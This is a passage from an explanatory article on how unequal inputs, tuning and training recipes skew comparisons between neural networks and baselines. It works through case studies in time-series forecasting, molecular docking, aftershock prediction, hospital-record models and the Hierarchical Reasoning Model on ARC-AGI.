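DLinear is behind FEDformer with four days of history and far ahead with two weeks. Moretti and colleagues warn against combining results from different papers like this, because small differences in set-up can change the scores, so it is uncertain which model is ahead with the shorter history. But DLinear's improvement of 0.238 is too large to come from such differences.

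Nie and colleagues also tried a 380-hour window in which they kept only every fourth hour and the last one. The model still received 96 values, but because they covered almost 16 days, its error fell from 0.518 to 0.447.

### One window for every model, or each model's best

Many later papers gave every model a 96-step window. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the comparison less fair. They tuned each model's window (96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 steps) along with its other settings. An automatic search ran 20 trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon and kept the settings with the lowest validation error. They averaged the test errors over five random seeds.

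Abdelmalak and colleagues ran most models in two versions, one that handles each series separately and one that combines the series. Models that handle series separately did best with an input window of 96 steps only 11% of the time, and mostly did best with 336 or 720. Models that combine series did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55% of cases. A fixed window of 96 therefore tends to favour models that combine series. When the researchers tuned the windows on seven standard datasets, the separate version won 21 of 28 comparisons against the combining version of the same model.

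Their clearest example of a reversal is between Crossformer and TimeMixer, which both combine series. On Weather, at the 96-step horizon, Crossformer beats TimeMixer with an input window of 96 and loses to it with a window of 336. A paper that used only one of these windows would have reported a clear winner, but which model won would have depended on the window.

The overall ranking in the study is less secure. PatchTST had the best average rank and won three of the seven datasets, but its scores on two of those three, Electricity and Traffic, came from another paper and not from the tuned runs. Each search also tried only 20 settings, though there were 800 combinations of window, layer sizes and number of layers, before counting the learning rate and dropout. At least one search seems to have failed. DLinear's error on Weather was 0.374 at the 96-step horizon but 0.210 at the harder 192-step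 horizon, and Zeng and colleagues had reached 0.176 at 96 steps with little tuning. With that figure, DLinear would have ranked fourth of ten on Weather instead of ninth.

A fixed window gives every model the same history, so no model can win simply by having more data. It also takes less computation, because researchers don't have to repeat every experiment with several windows. *TSPP* (2023) notes that long windows take longer to train on, so a search over windows with a fixed computing budget may find worse settings for the long ones. Some forecasters also have only a few days of data, as when a utility takes on a new customer.

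The case for tuning the window length is that older data is available in most applications, and a forecaster would use as much of it as helps. *TSPP* also describes the goal as forecasting from all the available history, whatever window length a model uses. A fixed window of 96 steps also suits some designs better than others. Giving every model a long window would not solve the problem, since the best length varies. *FAiT* (2026) reports that on ETTh1 both PatchTST and iTransformer improve up to moderate windows and get noticeably worse at 512 steps.

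Tuning the window seems the better rule when the question is which model forecasts best. Every model should have the same list of windows to choose from and the same budget for choosing. A fixed window is right for a narrower question, such as which model forecasts best from four days of data. Researchers could answer both questions by reporting each model's error at every window. The worst arrangement is a long window for the new model and a short one for its baselines. Abdelmalak and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that tried several windows for its own method but left the baselines at 96 time steps.

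The window also has to be chosen on the validation data. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (Sun, Wu and Boning, 2025) compared a simple feedforward network with iTransformer and the newer DUET, using the best window for each model. For Traffic and Electricity, the shortest option was 168 hours, so every window covered at least one full week. The simple network had the lowest error in 19 of 28 cases. However, Sun and colleagues chose the windows on the test set, which they disclose and explain as common practice in the field. All three models had this advantage, so the ranking is more believable than the error figures, though a model whose scores vary more between windows may have gained more from it.

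### What changes when the inputs match

In a 2026 ICML paper, Moretti and colleagues tested how much other unequal inputs matter. They used four datasets: Electricity, Weather, Traffic and Solar, which records the output of 137 solar plants every ten minutes. Unless stated otherwise, the window and the horizon were both 96 steps, and every score is an average over three runs.

They began with the calendar. iTransformer's original code includes the date and time as inputs, and the original code of PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer does not. Moretti and colleagues ran each model with and without the calendar, keeping its other settings the same:

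| Model | Traffic, no calendar | Traffic, calendar | Solar, no calendar | Solar, calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.648 | 0.609 | 0.285 | 0.246 |
| PatchTST | 0.383 | 0.355 | 0.225 | 0.196 |
| iTransformer | 0.444 | 0.409 | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Crossformer | 0.540 | 0.548 | 0.177 | 0.176 |

On the Solar dataset, nearly all of iTransformer's lead over PatchTST came from calendar information that PatchTST did not receive. As originally implemented, iTransformer scores 0.197 and PatchTST 0.225 (lower is better), an apparent improvement of 12%. When both models receive the calendar information, they score 0.197 and 0.196. When neither does, they score 0.221 and 0.225.

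The calendar probably helps on Solar for the same reason as in the weekly example. At ten-minute intervals, 96 steps cover only 16 hours, so for the first eight hours of the forecast, the window doesn't include the value from 24 hours earlier. The time of day partly makes up for this. The calendar can matter much less when the window is long. With 336 hours of history, DLinear scored 0.410 on Traffic without the calendar in Zeng and colleagues' study and 0.407 with it in this one.

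Calendar inputs do not help every model. With them, Crossformer's error hardly changed on Solar and rose slightly on Traffic, and DLinear did slightly worse on Weather. This is another reason to make an extra input optional for a baseline.

A less visible difference is whether the model has parameters of its own for each series. A fully shared model applies identical parameters to all 321 electricity customers. A *hybrid* model shares most of its parameters but also learns a few numbers for each customer, which can record, for example, that customer 17 uses most of its power at night. In effect, the model receives the customer's identity as an extra input. Researchers often leave this choice out of their papers, and Moretti and colleagues sometimes had to read the code to find it. TimeMixer's code has such parameters, inside a step that rescales the data, and iTransformer's does not. They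 ran both models both ways:

| Model | Parameters | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | Fully shared (original) | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.409 | 0.197 |
| iTransformer | Hybrid | 0.139 | 0.154 | 0.435 | 0.189 |
| TimeMixer | Fully shared | 0.180 | 0.178 | 0.463 | 0.367 |
| TimeMixer | Hybrid (original) | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.464 | 0.366 |

In their original forms, TimeMixer beats iTransformer on Electricity, with an error of 0.151 against 0.154. iTransformer wins when both are hybrid (0.139 against 0.151) and when both are fully shared (0.154 against 0.180). The same reversal happens on Weather. The original comparison ranks the models incorrectly on both datasets because only one of them has information about which series it is forecasting.

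The extra parameters in a hybrid model can increase error. On Traffic, they raised iTransformer's error from 0.409 to 0.435. A hybrid model also has no parameters for a customer who was absent from its training data, whereas a fully shared model can forecast for any customer. A researcher who needs forecasts for new customers should therefore compare fully shared models with one another.

Moretti and colleagues then asked how much the design matters once these inputs match. They gave every network in this experiment the calendar and parameters for each series, tuned its size, and lengthened the window to 336 steps on all datasets but Solar. They compared established forecasters with simple networks assembled from standard parts:

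| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 | 0.194 |
| Convolutional network | 0.130 | 0.148 | 0.364 | 0.193 |
| Plain Transformer | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.362 | 0.203 |
| TimeMixer | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.199 |
| PatchTST | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.345 | 0.197 |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 | 0.246 |

The simple networks match TimeMixer almost everywhere. PatchTST is ahead by about 3% on Electricity and 5% on Traffic. Its lead on Traffic disappears at longer horizons, where the plain Transformer has slightly lower errors, but its small lead on Electricity remains. So the design still makes some difference, and DLinear is clearly the weakest model in the table. (Moretti and colleagues also tested a recurrent network, but they report its error on Electricity as 0.147 in one table and 0.127 in another, so its rank is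 unclear.)

On Weather, an even simpler method, a linear model fitted separately to each of the 21 measurements, had the lowest squared error, 0.144. Moretti and colleagues point out that temperature and humidity are different quantities, so sharing one set of parameters between them makes little sense. However, the separate linear models had a higher mean absolute error than PatchTST, 0.209 against 0.195.

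They also tested the attention across series that gives iTransformer its name by replacing it with a feedforward layer that cannot combine series. With a 96-step window, the error went from 0.148 to 0.149 on Electricity, stayed at 0.171 on Weather, and fell from 0.393 to 0.390 on Traffic and from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar. Attention across series therefore reduced the error by at most 0.001 on these datasets.

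That may have more to do with the datasets than with attention. Abdelmalak and colleagues also tested models on six simulated physical and biological systems, such as a double pendulum, whose variables directly influence one another. On these systems, the versions that combine series won 18 of 24 comparisons, and DLinear had the highest error on five of the six.

In Moretti and colleagues' study, the hybrid iTransformer with the calendar scores 0.139 on Electricity in one experiment and 0.148 in another, where they had tuned it. Absolute scores vary between experiments, so only differences within one experiment are reliable. Brigato and colleagues had already found that no architecture is significantly ahead when all get the same tuning. Moretti and colleagues argue that fair tuning is not enough if the models still differ in other ways, such as their histories and extra inputs. They propose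 that authors declare these details on a standard form, the forecasting model card.

Moretti and colleagues did not test *foundation models* for forecasting, which are large networks trained in advance on many collections of series and then applied to new ones. The newest established models in the study date from 2024, and each network trained only on the dataset it was forecasting. Moretti and colleagues call the recent results of foundation models striking, but they expect the same problems of comparison to arise and leave the tests to future work. Their results are therefore not evidence that a foundation model's lead over a model such as PatchTST comes only from unequal inputs.

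Such a test would need extra controls. A hybrid baseline is fitted to the series it forecasts, which gives it an advantage over a foundation model that has no parameters fitted to that series. But the foundation model has trained on far more data, which might include the benchmark's own series.

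## Standard methods in science and medicine run without a key input

The baselines in the forecasting studies were mostly general-purpose models, and giving them a longer history or the date took little effort. In science and medicine, a new network often competes with a method that specialists have developed over decades and run in a particular way. A team that knows neural networks better than it knows the field can easily leave out an input that a specialist would have supplied.

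### Docking a drug molecule into a protein

Many drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein. *Molecular docking* means predicting how they attach. Given the three-dimensional structure of the protein and the chemical structure of the small molecule, or *ligand*, a program predicts the ligand's position, its orientation and how it bends. Position and orientation take three numbers each, and every bond that can rotate adds one more. The ligand usually settles into a hollow in the protein called the *binding site*, or pocket.

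Conventional docking programs, such as the commercial program Glide, have two parts. A physics-based scoring function estimates how good a ligand's placement is, and a search procedure keeps altering the placement to improve the score. The user normally tells the program where the binding site is, which is often known from earlier experiments with another ligand.

To grade a prediction, researchers compare it with the placement found in an experiment. They calculate the root mean square deviation (RMSD) over the ligand's $n$ atoms, leaving out hydrogen:

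$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the true position of atom $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ is the predicted one. A prediction counts as a success if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. Suppose a ligand has 30 atoms, and a program puts 20 of them in exactly the right place and the other 10 each 3.5 Å away from their true positions. The RMSD is 2.02 Å, so the prediction fails, just as it would if the ligand were on the wrong side of the protein.

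Corso, Stärk and colleagues (2022), in *DiffDock*, introduced a network that starts from random placements and refines them in small steps. It produces 40 candidates for each ligand, and a second network picks the one most likely to be within 2 Å. The team trained DiffDock on about 17,000 known structures of proteins with their ligands, all from before 2019, and tested it on 363 newer ones. Every method in the comparison received the protein and the ligand but not the binding site, a setting known as *blind docking*. These are the success rates, in percent:

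| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Glide | 21.8 |
| Gnina (a conventional search scored by a neural network) | 22.9 |
| TANKBind (an earlier network) | 20.4 |
| P2Rank finds a site, then Gnina docks there | 28.8 |
| DiffDock | 38.2 |

Regina Barzilay, who asked Daumé in 2005 whether his baselines had the same information as his system, co-wrote DiffDock. Its comparison with Glide meets her standard for inputs at prediction time, but people don't normally run Glide without specifying the binding site. In a later test, Glide had to fit the ligand into a box 25 Å on each side, placed around the known site. A box around a whole protein 75 Å across would have 27 times that volume and many more hollows where a wrong placement could score well. A program could in principle work out the site from the protein's structure, so leaving it out hardly raises the lowest achievable error, but it makes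 the search far harder.

Conventional docking programs work best when given a binding site, so Corso and colleagues also paired them with site-finding programs such as P2Rank. DiffDock beat the best of these pairs by 9.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports the larger margin over traditional docking, 38% against 23%.

#### The same test with the site supplied

Jain, Cleves and Walters (2024), in *Deep-Learning Based Docking Methods*, reran the comparison with conventional programs set up the usual way. Jain and Cleves work for the company that makes Surflex-Dock, one of the programs they tested, and Walters works for a drug developer. They kept the 290 test cases whose ligand structures passed automatic quality checks and agreed with the files used for DiffDock. DiffDock succeeded on 45% of these cases, above its published rate of 38%, so the selection did not lower its score.

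| Method | Binding site | First guess succeeds | One of top five guesses succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surflex-Dock | Given | 68% | 81% |
| Glide | Given | 67% | 73% |
| AutoDock Vina | Given | about 47% | about 73% |
| DiffDock | Not given | 45% | 51% |

Glide's success rate rose from about 22% to 67% when it was given the location to search. The two figures come from slightly different sets of cases, but the difference is far too large for that to matter much. Jain and colleagues' connection to Surflex-Dock can't explain the result, because Glide is a rival company's product and did almost as well as Surflex-Dock on the first guess. The lead over DiffDock is less clear for Vina, an open-source program. Jain and colleagues put it at 20 to 25 percentage points, but that is true only of the top five guesses. On the first guess, Vina leads by about 2 points.

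This second comparison is also unequal, but in the opposite direction. DiffDock cannot take a binding site as input, so it had to search the whole protein while its competitors searched one small region. The researchers also placed the search box around the ligand's true position. A chemist designing a new drug would have to take the site from an older structure with a different ligand, which gives a less exact location. A chemist who already knows the site can use the comparison of 68% with 45% to choose a tool, but it doesn't show that Surflex-Dock makes better use of the same information.

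Jain and colleagues also tested Surflex-Dock without giving it the binding site. The program searched each protein for hollows, docked the ligand into as many as ten of them, and ranked all the placements by score. At a limit of 2 Å, its first guess succeeded about as often as DiffDock's. Among the top five guesses it was about 10 percentage points ahead, and with a stricter limit of 1 Å it was 15 to 20 points ahead. They describe Surflex-Dock as doing "much better" in this condition, which overstates the result for the first guess at 2 Å. But the results do show that DiffDock's large lead over conventional programs depended on which program it was compared with and how that program searched.

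Neural networks may be better than traditional methods at finding the binding site but not at placing the ligand in it. *Do deep learning models really outperform traditional approaches in molecular docking?*, a 2023 workshop paper, tested the two steps separately. The deep learning models were good at finding the pocket, and the traditional methods were better at docking into a specified pocket. This fits the other results, in which DiffDock did well when finding the site was part of the task, but conventional programs did better when the site was given.

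#### What DiffDock already knew about the sites

Even in the blind test, DiffDock had more information than Surflex-Dock. DiffDock's 17,000 training structures often showed where ligands attach to a test case's protein or a very similar one, while Surflex-Dock used no earlier structures. For one test case, an inhibitor of an HIV protein, the training data contained 159 structures with a closely matching pocket, and some of their ligands differed from the test ligand by only a few atoms.

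Jain and colleagues searched the training set for such near neighbours, meaning structures with both a similar ligand and a similar binding site. They found one for 191 of the 290 test cases:

| Test cases | Number | DiffDock's first guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| With a near neighbour in training | 191 | 57% |
| Without one | 99 | about 21% |

Of the 191 cases, 24 had an almost identical ligand in the training data, and DiffDock succeeded on more than 90% of those. Jain and colleagues conclude that DiffDock had learned a kind of table lookup.

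The evidence for this is good but incomplete, because the paper gives the success rates of Glide and Surflex-Dock only for the whole set, not for the 99 unfamiliar cases. Those cases might be harder for every method. If Glide also did much worse on them, the drop from 57% to 21% would partly reflect their difficulty.

Letting a model use earlier structures is also defensible, because chemists have them and learning from them is useful. A fair control would let the conventional program use them too, for example by taking the binding site from the training protein most like the test protein. If the conventional program matched DiffDock with that simple aid, the training data would explain DiffDock's success better than its design does. The control would not show how useful it is to look up earlier structures, since Jain and colleagues point out that drug designers mostly care about ligands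 unlike any known before. They recommend training on the oldest 25% of structures and testing on the other 75%, instead of DiffDock's split of 98% and 2%.

#### Where docking stands now

Three of DiffDock's developers had begun work on unfamiliar pockets before Jain and colleagues published. They released a successor, DiffDock-L, with three new co-authors in early 2024. Other groups built networks that accept a binding site as input. *PoseX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of all kinds and reported results separately for those that receive the site and those that don't.

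Their test structures date from 2022 to the start of 2025, after the training data of every network they tested. They set two tasks. In *self-docking*, the program puts a ligand back into the protein structure that it came from, so the pocket already has the right shape for it. All the tests described so far were of this kind. In *cross-docking*, the protein structure comes from an experiment with a different ligand, which is closer to what a drug designer faces. The figures are percentages of first guesses within 2 Å, after a clean-up step that uses physics to push overlapping atoms apart:

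| Method | Binding site | Self-docking | Cross-docking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurfDock (network) | Given | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| Gnina | Given | 64.4 | 54.1 |
| DiffDock-Pocket (network) | Given | 52.6 | 58.5 |
| Glide | Given | 47.9 | 38.4 |
| AlphaFold 3 (network) | Not given | 60.3 | 68.8 |
| DiffDock-L (network) | Not given | 47.1 | 54.7 |
| DiffDock (network) | Not given | 36.8 | 47.1 |

The best networks now beat the conventional programs when both receive the site, which DiffDock had not shown. SurfDock leads Gnina by about 14 points in self-docking and 23 in cross-docking. Gnina is the strongest of the methods that Jiang and colleagues class as physics-based, though it scores placements with a neural network. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shape of the protein and the placement of the ligand together, beats Glide on both tasks without receiving the site. DiffDock-Pocket, a version of DiffDock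 that receives the site, scores 15.8 points more than DiffDock in self-docking, but it also lets the pocket change shape, so the site may not account for the whole gain.

Glide's 47.9% is far below the 67% that Jain and colleagues measured. The rates are not comparable because the two studies used different structures and prepared them differently. But results for conventional programs vary a lot with the test set or set-up, so the size of any network's lead over Glide is uncertain.

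The clean-up step also matters. Some networks produce placements that are nearly correct but physically impossible, with ligand atoms too close to protein atoms. When Jiang and colleagues counted only physically plausible placements in self-docking, the clean-up raised SurfDock's score from 41.7% to 73.7% and Gnina's from 60.5% to 61.8%. A study that skipped the clean-up would therefore rank Gnina first if it checked for plausibility and SurfDock first if it didn't.

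The same benchmark helps to answer the open question about DiffDock's 99 unfamiliar cases. Jiang and colleagues divided the proteins in the cross-docking task into 96 whose pockets resembled one published before 2022 and 13 whose pockets didn't. These are the average errors in ångströms:

| Method | Familiar pockets | Unfamiliar pockets |
|---|---|---|
| SurfDock | 1.56 | 2.39 |
| Gnina | 2.64 | 3.01 |
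| Glide | 3.96 | 3.47 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2.21 | 4.44 |
| DiffDock | 3.54 | 6.69 |
| DiffDock-L | 3.18 | 6.57 |

Glide did slightly better on the unfamiliar pockets, so they do not seem inherently harder. DiffDock's error nearly doubled on them, which supports the claim that it owed much of its success to similar structures in its training data. DiffDock-L improved on DiffDock overall but hardly at all on unfamiliar pockets. SurfDock's error also rose but remained the lowest in the table, so its lead does not come only from having seen similar pockets in training. With only 13 unfamiliar proteins, the exact figures are uncertain.

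### Forecasting where aftershocks will strike

A large earthquake, the *mainshock*, sets off smaller ones called aftershocks. Seismologists have reliable rules for the size of the largest aftershock and how quickly aftershocks die away, but forecasting their locations is harder. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to forecast these locations. They divided the ground around 118 mainshocks into cubes five kilometres on a side and predicted which cubes would contain an aftershock within a year. They used about a quarter of the mainshocks as test data.

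A mainshock changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and six numbers describe the change at any point. For each cube, the network received the absolute values of those six numbers and the same values with a minus sign, so six of its 12 inputs added no information. The network had six layers and 13,451 parameters.

The standard method was the *Coulomb failure stress change*, which reduces the six numbers to one. It is the rise in the stress that pushes the two sides of a fault past each other, plus a fraction of any fall in the stress that clamps them together. Calculating it requires assuming which way the faults in each cube run and how much friction they have. DeVries and colleagues assumed that all the faults ran parallel to the mainshock's fault. Because the signs in the calculation can be ambiguous, they tried four versions for each earthquake and kept the best, a choice that favoured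 the baseline.

They evaluated the forecasts by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen cube with an aftershock gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cube without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.849 and the Coulomb criterion's was 0.583.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, repeated the experiment on the same data. They then replaced the network with a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Its single input was the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components. Another version ignored stress altogether and used the distance from the cube to the fault rupture and the average distance by which the fault slipped:

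| Forecast | Inputs per cube | Fitted parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb criterion | 1 | None | 0.583 |
| Network | 12 | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| Regression on summed stress | 1 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Regression on distance and slip | 2 | 3 | 0.86 |

The last model is simple enough to write out:

$$\Pr(\text{aftershock}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10.18\,-\,2.32\log_{10} r\,+\,1.16\log_{10} d)}}$$

Here $r$ is the distance to the rupture and $d$ is the slip, both in metres. Since 2.32 is twice 1.16, the model ranks cubes by $d/r^2$. For a slip of one metre, it gives a probability of 0.71 at 10 kilometres and 0.19 at 100 kilometres. These values overstate the real chances, because the training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks, and in reality most cubes have none. Of the cubes that the model marks as likely, 5.4% contain an aftershock, the same share as for the network.

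Unlike the docking programs, the Coulomb criterion received its usual input. The network did not need extra stress values to beat it, since one well-chosen number did as well as 12. Aftershocks cluster around the fault in every direction, and the size of the stress change is also largest there, so it indicates how close a place is to the fault. The Coulomb criterion can be negative right beside the fault, and it then forecasts few aftershocks where many occur. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suspects that this depends on how DeVries and colleagues calculated it. If the calculation assumed that the mainshock relieves all the stress in the region, he expects the criterion to score about 0.85 as well, though he calls this speculation and has not tested it.

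Much of this was already in the original paper. DeVries and colleagues reported that any of three simple stress measures could explain more than 98% of the variation in the network's forecast, at least for idealised faults. In one of their figures, two such measures each have an AUC of about 0.847 on the test data. Brendan Meade, the paper's senior author, made this point in his reply in *Nature*. Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) quotes him as calling the closeness of simple models to the network "a core result of our paper". On this view, the network was a way to discover which physical quantity matters.

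The paper did report the simple measures, as Meade says, but it did not use them as the baseline. Its abstract compares the network only with the Coulomb criterion, 0.849 against 0.583, so someone who read only those scores would credit deep learning with a gain that a single stress measure also provides. The claim of discovery is also weaker than it looks. According to Mignan and Broccardo, the same research group had published AUC scores of about 0.85 for these measures in 2017, the year before the network paper.

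Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at the company DataRobot, separately objected that the network scored higher on the test data than on its training data, which he took as a sign that information had leaked between the two. His notes, *aftershocks issues*, also report similar results from 1,500 rows of data, when the original used 4.7 million. Synced reports that DeVries and Meade rejected the criticism and that *Nature* declined to issue a correction. The higher test score is weak evidence of a leak, because an easier test set could also produce it. The similar results from less data fit Mignan and Broccardo's finding that the pattern is simple.

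Neural networks may still be useful for other earthquake problems. A *Nature* news item, reposted as Human Progress' *AI predicts how many earthquake aftershocks will strike*, describes three later deep learning models that beat a leading conventional forecasting model in current use. That is much stronger evidence for networks than beating the Coulomb criterion, though the article calls the findings preliminary and limited to situations such as the aftermath of a large earthquake.

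### Predicting outcomes from hospital records

Hospitals use simple scores to identify patients in danger. Most prediction models built from electronic records use few variables, with a median of 27 according to a review cited in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018). Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues instead tested models that use the whole record, with data from 216,221 stays at two American university hospitals. They turned each patient's history into a chronological sequence of items, such as drug names and blood pressure readings. At one hospital, the items also included every word of the doctors' notes. By discharge, an average stay had 216,744 items.

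Three kinds of model, two of them standard network designs and the third a network combined with simple decision rules, learned from these sequences, and the researchers combined their predictions. As baselines they fitted logistic regressions to the same patients, using short lists of variables based on published scores. For predicting death in hospital, the list had 28 items: blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and 24 common laboratory tests. These are the AUC scores at the two hospitals, A and B:

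| Prediction | Networks, A | Baseline, A | Networks, B | Baseline, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, one day after admission | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Unplanned return within 30 days, at discharge | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Stay of a week or more, one day after admission | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

To catch 80% of the 170 deaths in hospital A's test data, doctors would have to examine about 1,000 flagged patients with the networks and about 1,950 with the baseline, or 7.4 and 14.3 patients for each death caught.

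But the networks also received the patient's age, diagnoses, drugs and earlier hospital stays, which the baseline for deaths did not. No architecture could recover that information from the baseline's 28 recent measurements. The networks' scores show how much the input matters. At hospital A, they predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.87 a day before admission, 0.90 at admission and 0.95 a day later. At hospital B, the scores were 0.81, 0.90 and 0.93. The day of data after admission raised the AUC by 0.05 at hospital A and 0.03 at hospital B, around half of the networks' lead over the baseline at each hospital.

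At admission, the networks scored 0.90 at both hospitals, higher than the baseline scored a day later (0.85 at hospital A and 0.86 at hospital B). By then, the baseline had a full day of measurements from the hospital. The networks had only the records available at admission, but these included the patient's earlier history, which the baseline never received.

The short-list models may also be weak baselines. Rajkomar and colleagues built their own baselines because results from studies of different patients are hard to compare. But their baseline for predicting deaths in hospital reached an AUC of only 0.85 and 0.86, while the best published model they know of reached 0.91 on other patients. Their networks reached 0.92 to 0.94.

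Measuring what the networks themselves add requires comparing them with a simple model that receives the full record. The paper's supplement describes further baselines, and slides from Mahidol University that summarise the paper list one called "full feature simple", a logistic regression. The networks should be compared with this model, but the main text compares them only with the short-list models.

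Rajkomar and colleagues say their main contribution, rather than improved scores, is a network that can use a hospital's raw records without anyone choosing variables or converting the data into a common format by hand. That manual work commonly takes up most of the effort of building such a model. Their comparison gives reasonably good support to the claim that this technique makes more data usable, and it also shows that the system would beat the kind of score that hospitals use. It doesn't show that a neural network is needed, because a regression fitted to the same automatically prepared records would save most of the same labour.

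Rajkomar and colleagues decline to attribute any difference between the two hospitals' scores to the doctors' notes, because only hospital B's data included notes and the hospitals treat different patients. They leave measuring the contribution of each type of data to later work.

The question matters because simple models do well on this kind of data when they receive enough of each patient's record. Logistic regression and gradient boosting (which adds together many small decision trees) remain highly effective for predicting the onset of a disease from structured health records, especially with smaller datasets and when a model is tested on patients from a health system it was not trained on. Such models have more difficulty using free text and the order of events, so networks may have a larger advantage on full records like these. Running the regression with everything in the record,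 and the networks with only the 28 measurements, would show how large that advantage is.

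## Gains from the training procedure credited to the architecture

Two models can receive the same inputs but be trained very differently. A team that designs a new network usually also develops a training recipe for it. Suppose the electricity team trains its new network on altered copies of the demand records, averages the parameters during training, and runs training ten times as long, while the standard network gets one plain run. The new network's lower error then comes from the design and the training recipe together. Separating their effects requires training the standard network with the new recipe.

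About two months after the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) paper appeared, another group tested how much of the model's gains came from the training procedure rather than the architecture.

### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts. HRM has 27 million parameters, very few compared with a language model, and solved 40.3% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set. (ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports the claimed score as 41%.) OpenAI's o3-mini-high had solved 34.5%.

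The name refers to the innermost part of the system, two modules that are each a four-layer Transformer. The fast module works on details and the slow one is meant to plan. Each keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates as it runs:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H + z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle, $f_L$ and $z_L$ are the fast module and its state, and $f_H$ and $z_H$ are the slow module and its state. The fast module runs twice, then the slow module runs once, and this cycle repeats once. After these six runs, an output layer turns the slow state into an answer grid.

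An *outer loop* around the modules feeds both states back in for another pass, up to 16 times, to refine the answer. During training, the system measures the error and updates the parameters after each pass, a practice known as *deep supervision*. A learned halting score lets training move on early from a puzzle the model has solved.

The third part is data augmentation. The developers made about 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids and swapping their colours. At test time HRM solves 1,000 altered copies of the test grid, reverses the alterations, and submits the two most common answers.

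Finally, every task has a *puzzle identifier*, a learned code that accompanies each of its grids. HRM receives each of a task's example pairs as a separate training example, not alongside the test grid, so only the identifier connects the pairs to the test grid. The model has to learn during training which rule goes with which identifier, so it cannot solve a task whose identifier is new to it.

Only the two modules are specific to HRM's hierarchical design. An ordinary Transformer could also use the outer loop, the augmentation and the identifiers. Wang, Li and colleagues' baseline, a Transformer of the same size, scored 21.0%. They describe it as having HRM's exact training setup, but they credit the "more than a twofold" improvement to the hierarchy and the halting mechanism together, which suggests that the baseline had no outer loop.

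### The same training with an ordinary Transformer

ARC Prize first checked the headline result. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of 100 *semi-private* tasks, which ARC Prize keeps offline so that developers cannot fit their models to them. This was nine points below HRM's score on the public tasks. The drop is on the high side of normal, but the two sets were never matched for difficulty, and a model that had merely overfitted the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. HRM's ability was therefore real, though it scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

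ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with a Transformer of about 27 million parameters and kept the rest of the pipeline. The Transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, without any tuning. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, quotes more exact figures from the analysis, which fill in most of a two-by-two table. The entry marked "about" rests on ARC Prize's statement that the two models were on par with a single pass. Scores are percentages of public evaluation tasks:

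| Architecture | One pass, no refinement | With the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Same-size Transformer | about 19 | 35.7 |
| HRM | 19 | 39.0 |

The original paper's comparison, 21.0% against 40.3%, appears to be between a Transformer without the refinement loop and HRM with it. The loop adds about 17 points to the Transformer's score and 20 to HRM's. The hierarchy adds nothing without the loop and 3.3 points with it. Most of the loop's benefit comes early, since the first refinement step added 13 points and eight passes doubled the score of one.

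The loop is used both in training and in computing answers, so it could count as architecture. ARC Prize separated these two roles by training a model with 16 passes and allowing it only one pass at test time. The model still scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, so on these puzzles the loop helps mainly by changing what the network learns.

HRM was still a few points ahead whenever the loop ran more than once, but its hierarchical design may not account for the whole gap. The Transformer had as many parameters as HRM but used less computation. HRM's six module runs put the puzzle through 24 layers in each pass, whereas the same-size Transformer in the original paper has eight. ARC Prize suggests that the extra computation may explain part of the gap, which narrowed as the number of passes grew. Tuning the Transformer could have narrowed it further. A Transformer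 that used as much computation as HRM would have been a useful third model.

### Training on the examples of the evaluation tasks

HRM's training data covered 960 tasks: 400 from the official training set, 160 from a related benchmark called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks. From the evaluation tasks, HRM trained only on the example pairs, which every solver receives as part of the question. It never received the output grids on which it would be graded, so the test answers did not leak into training.

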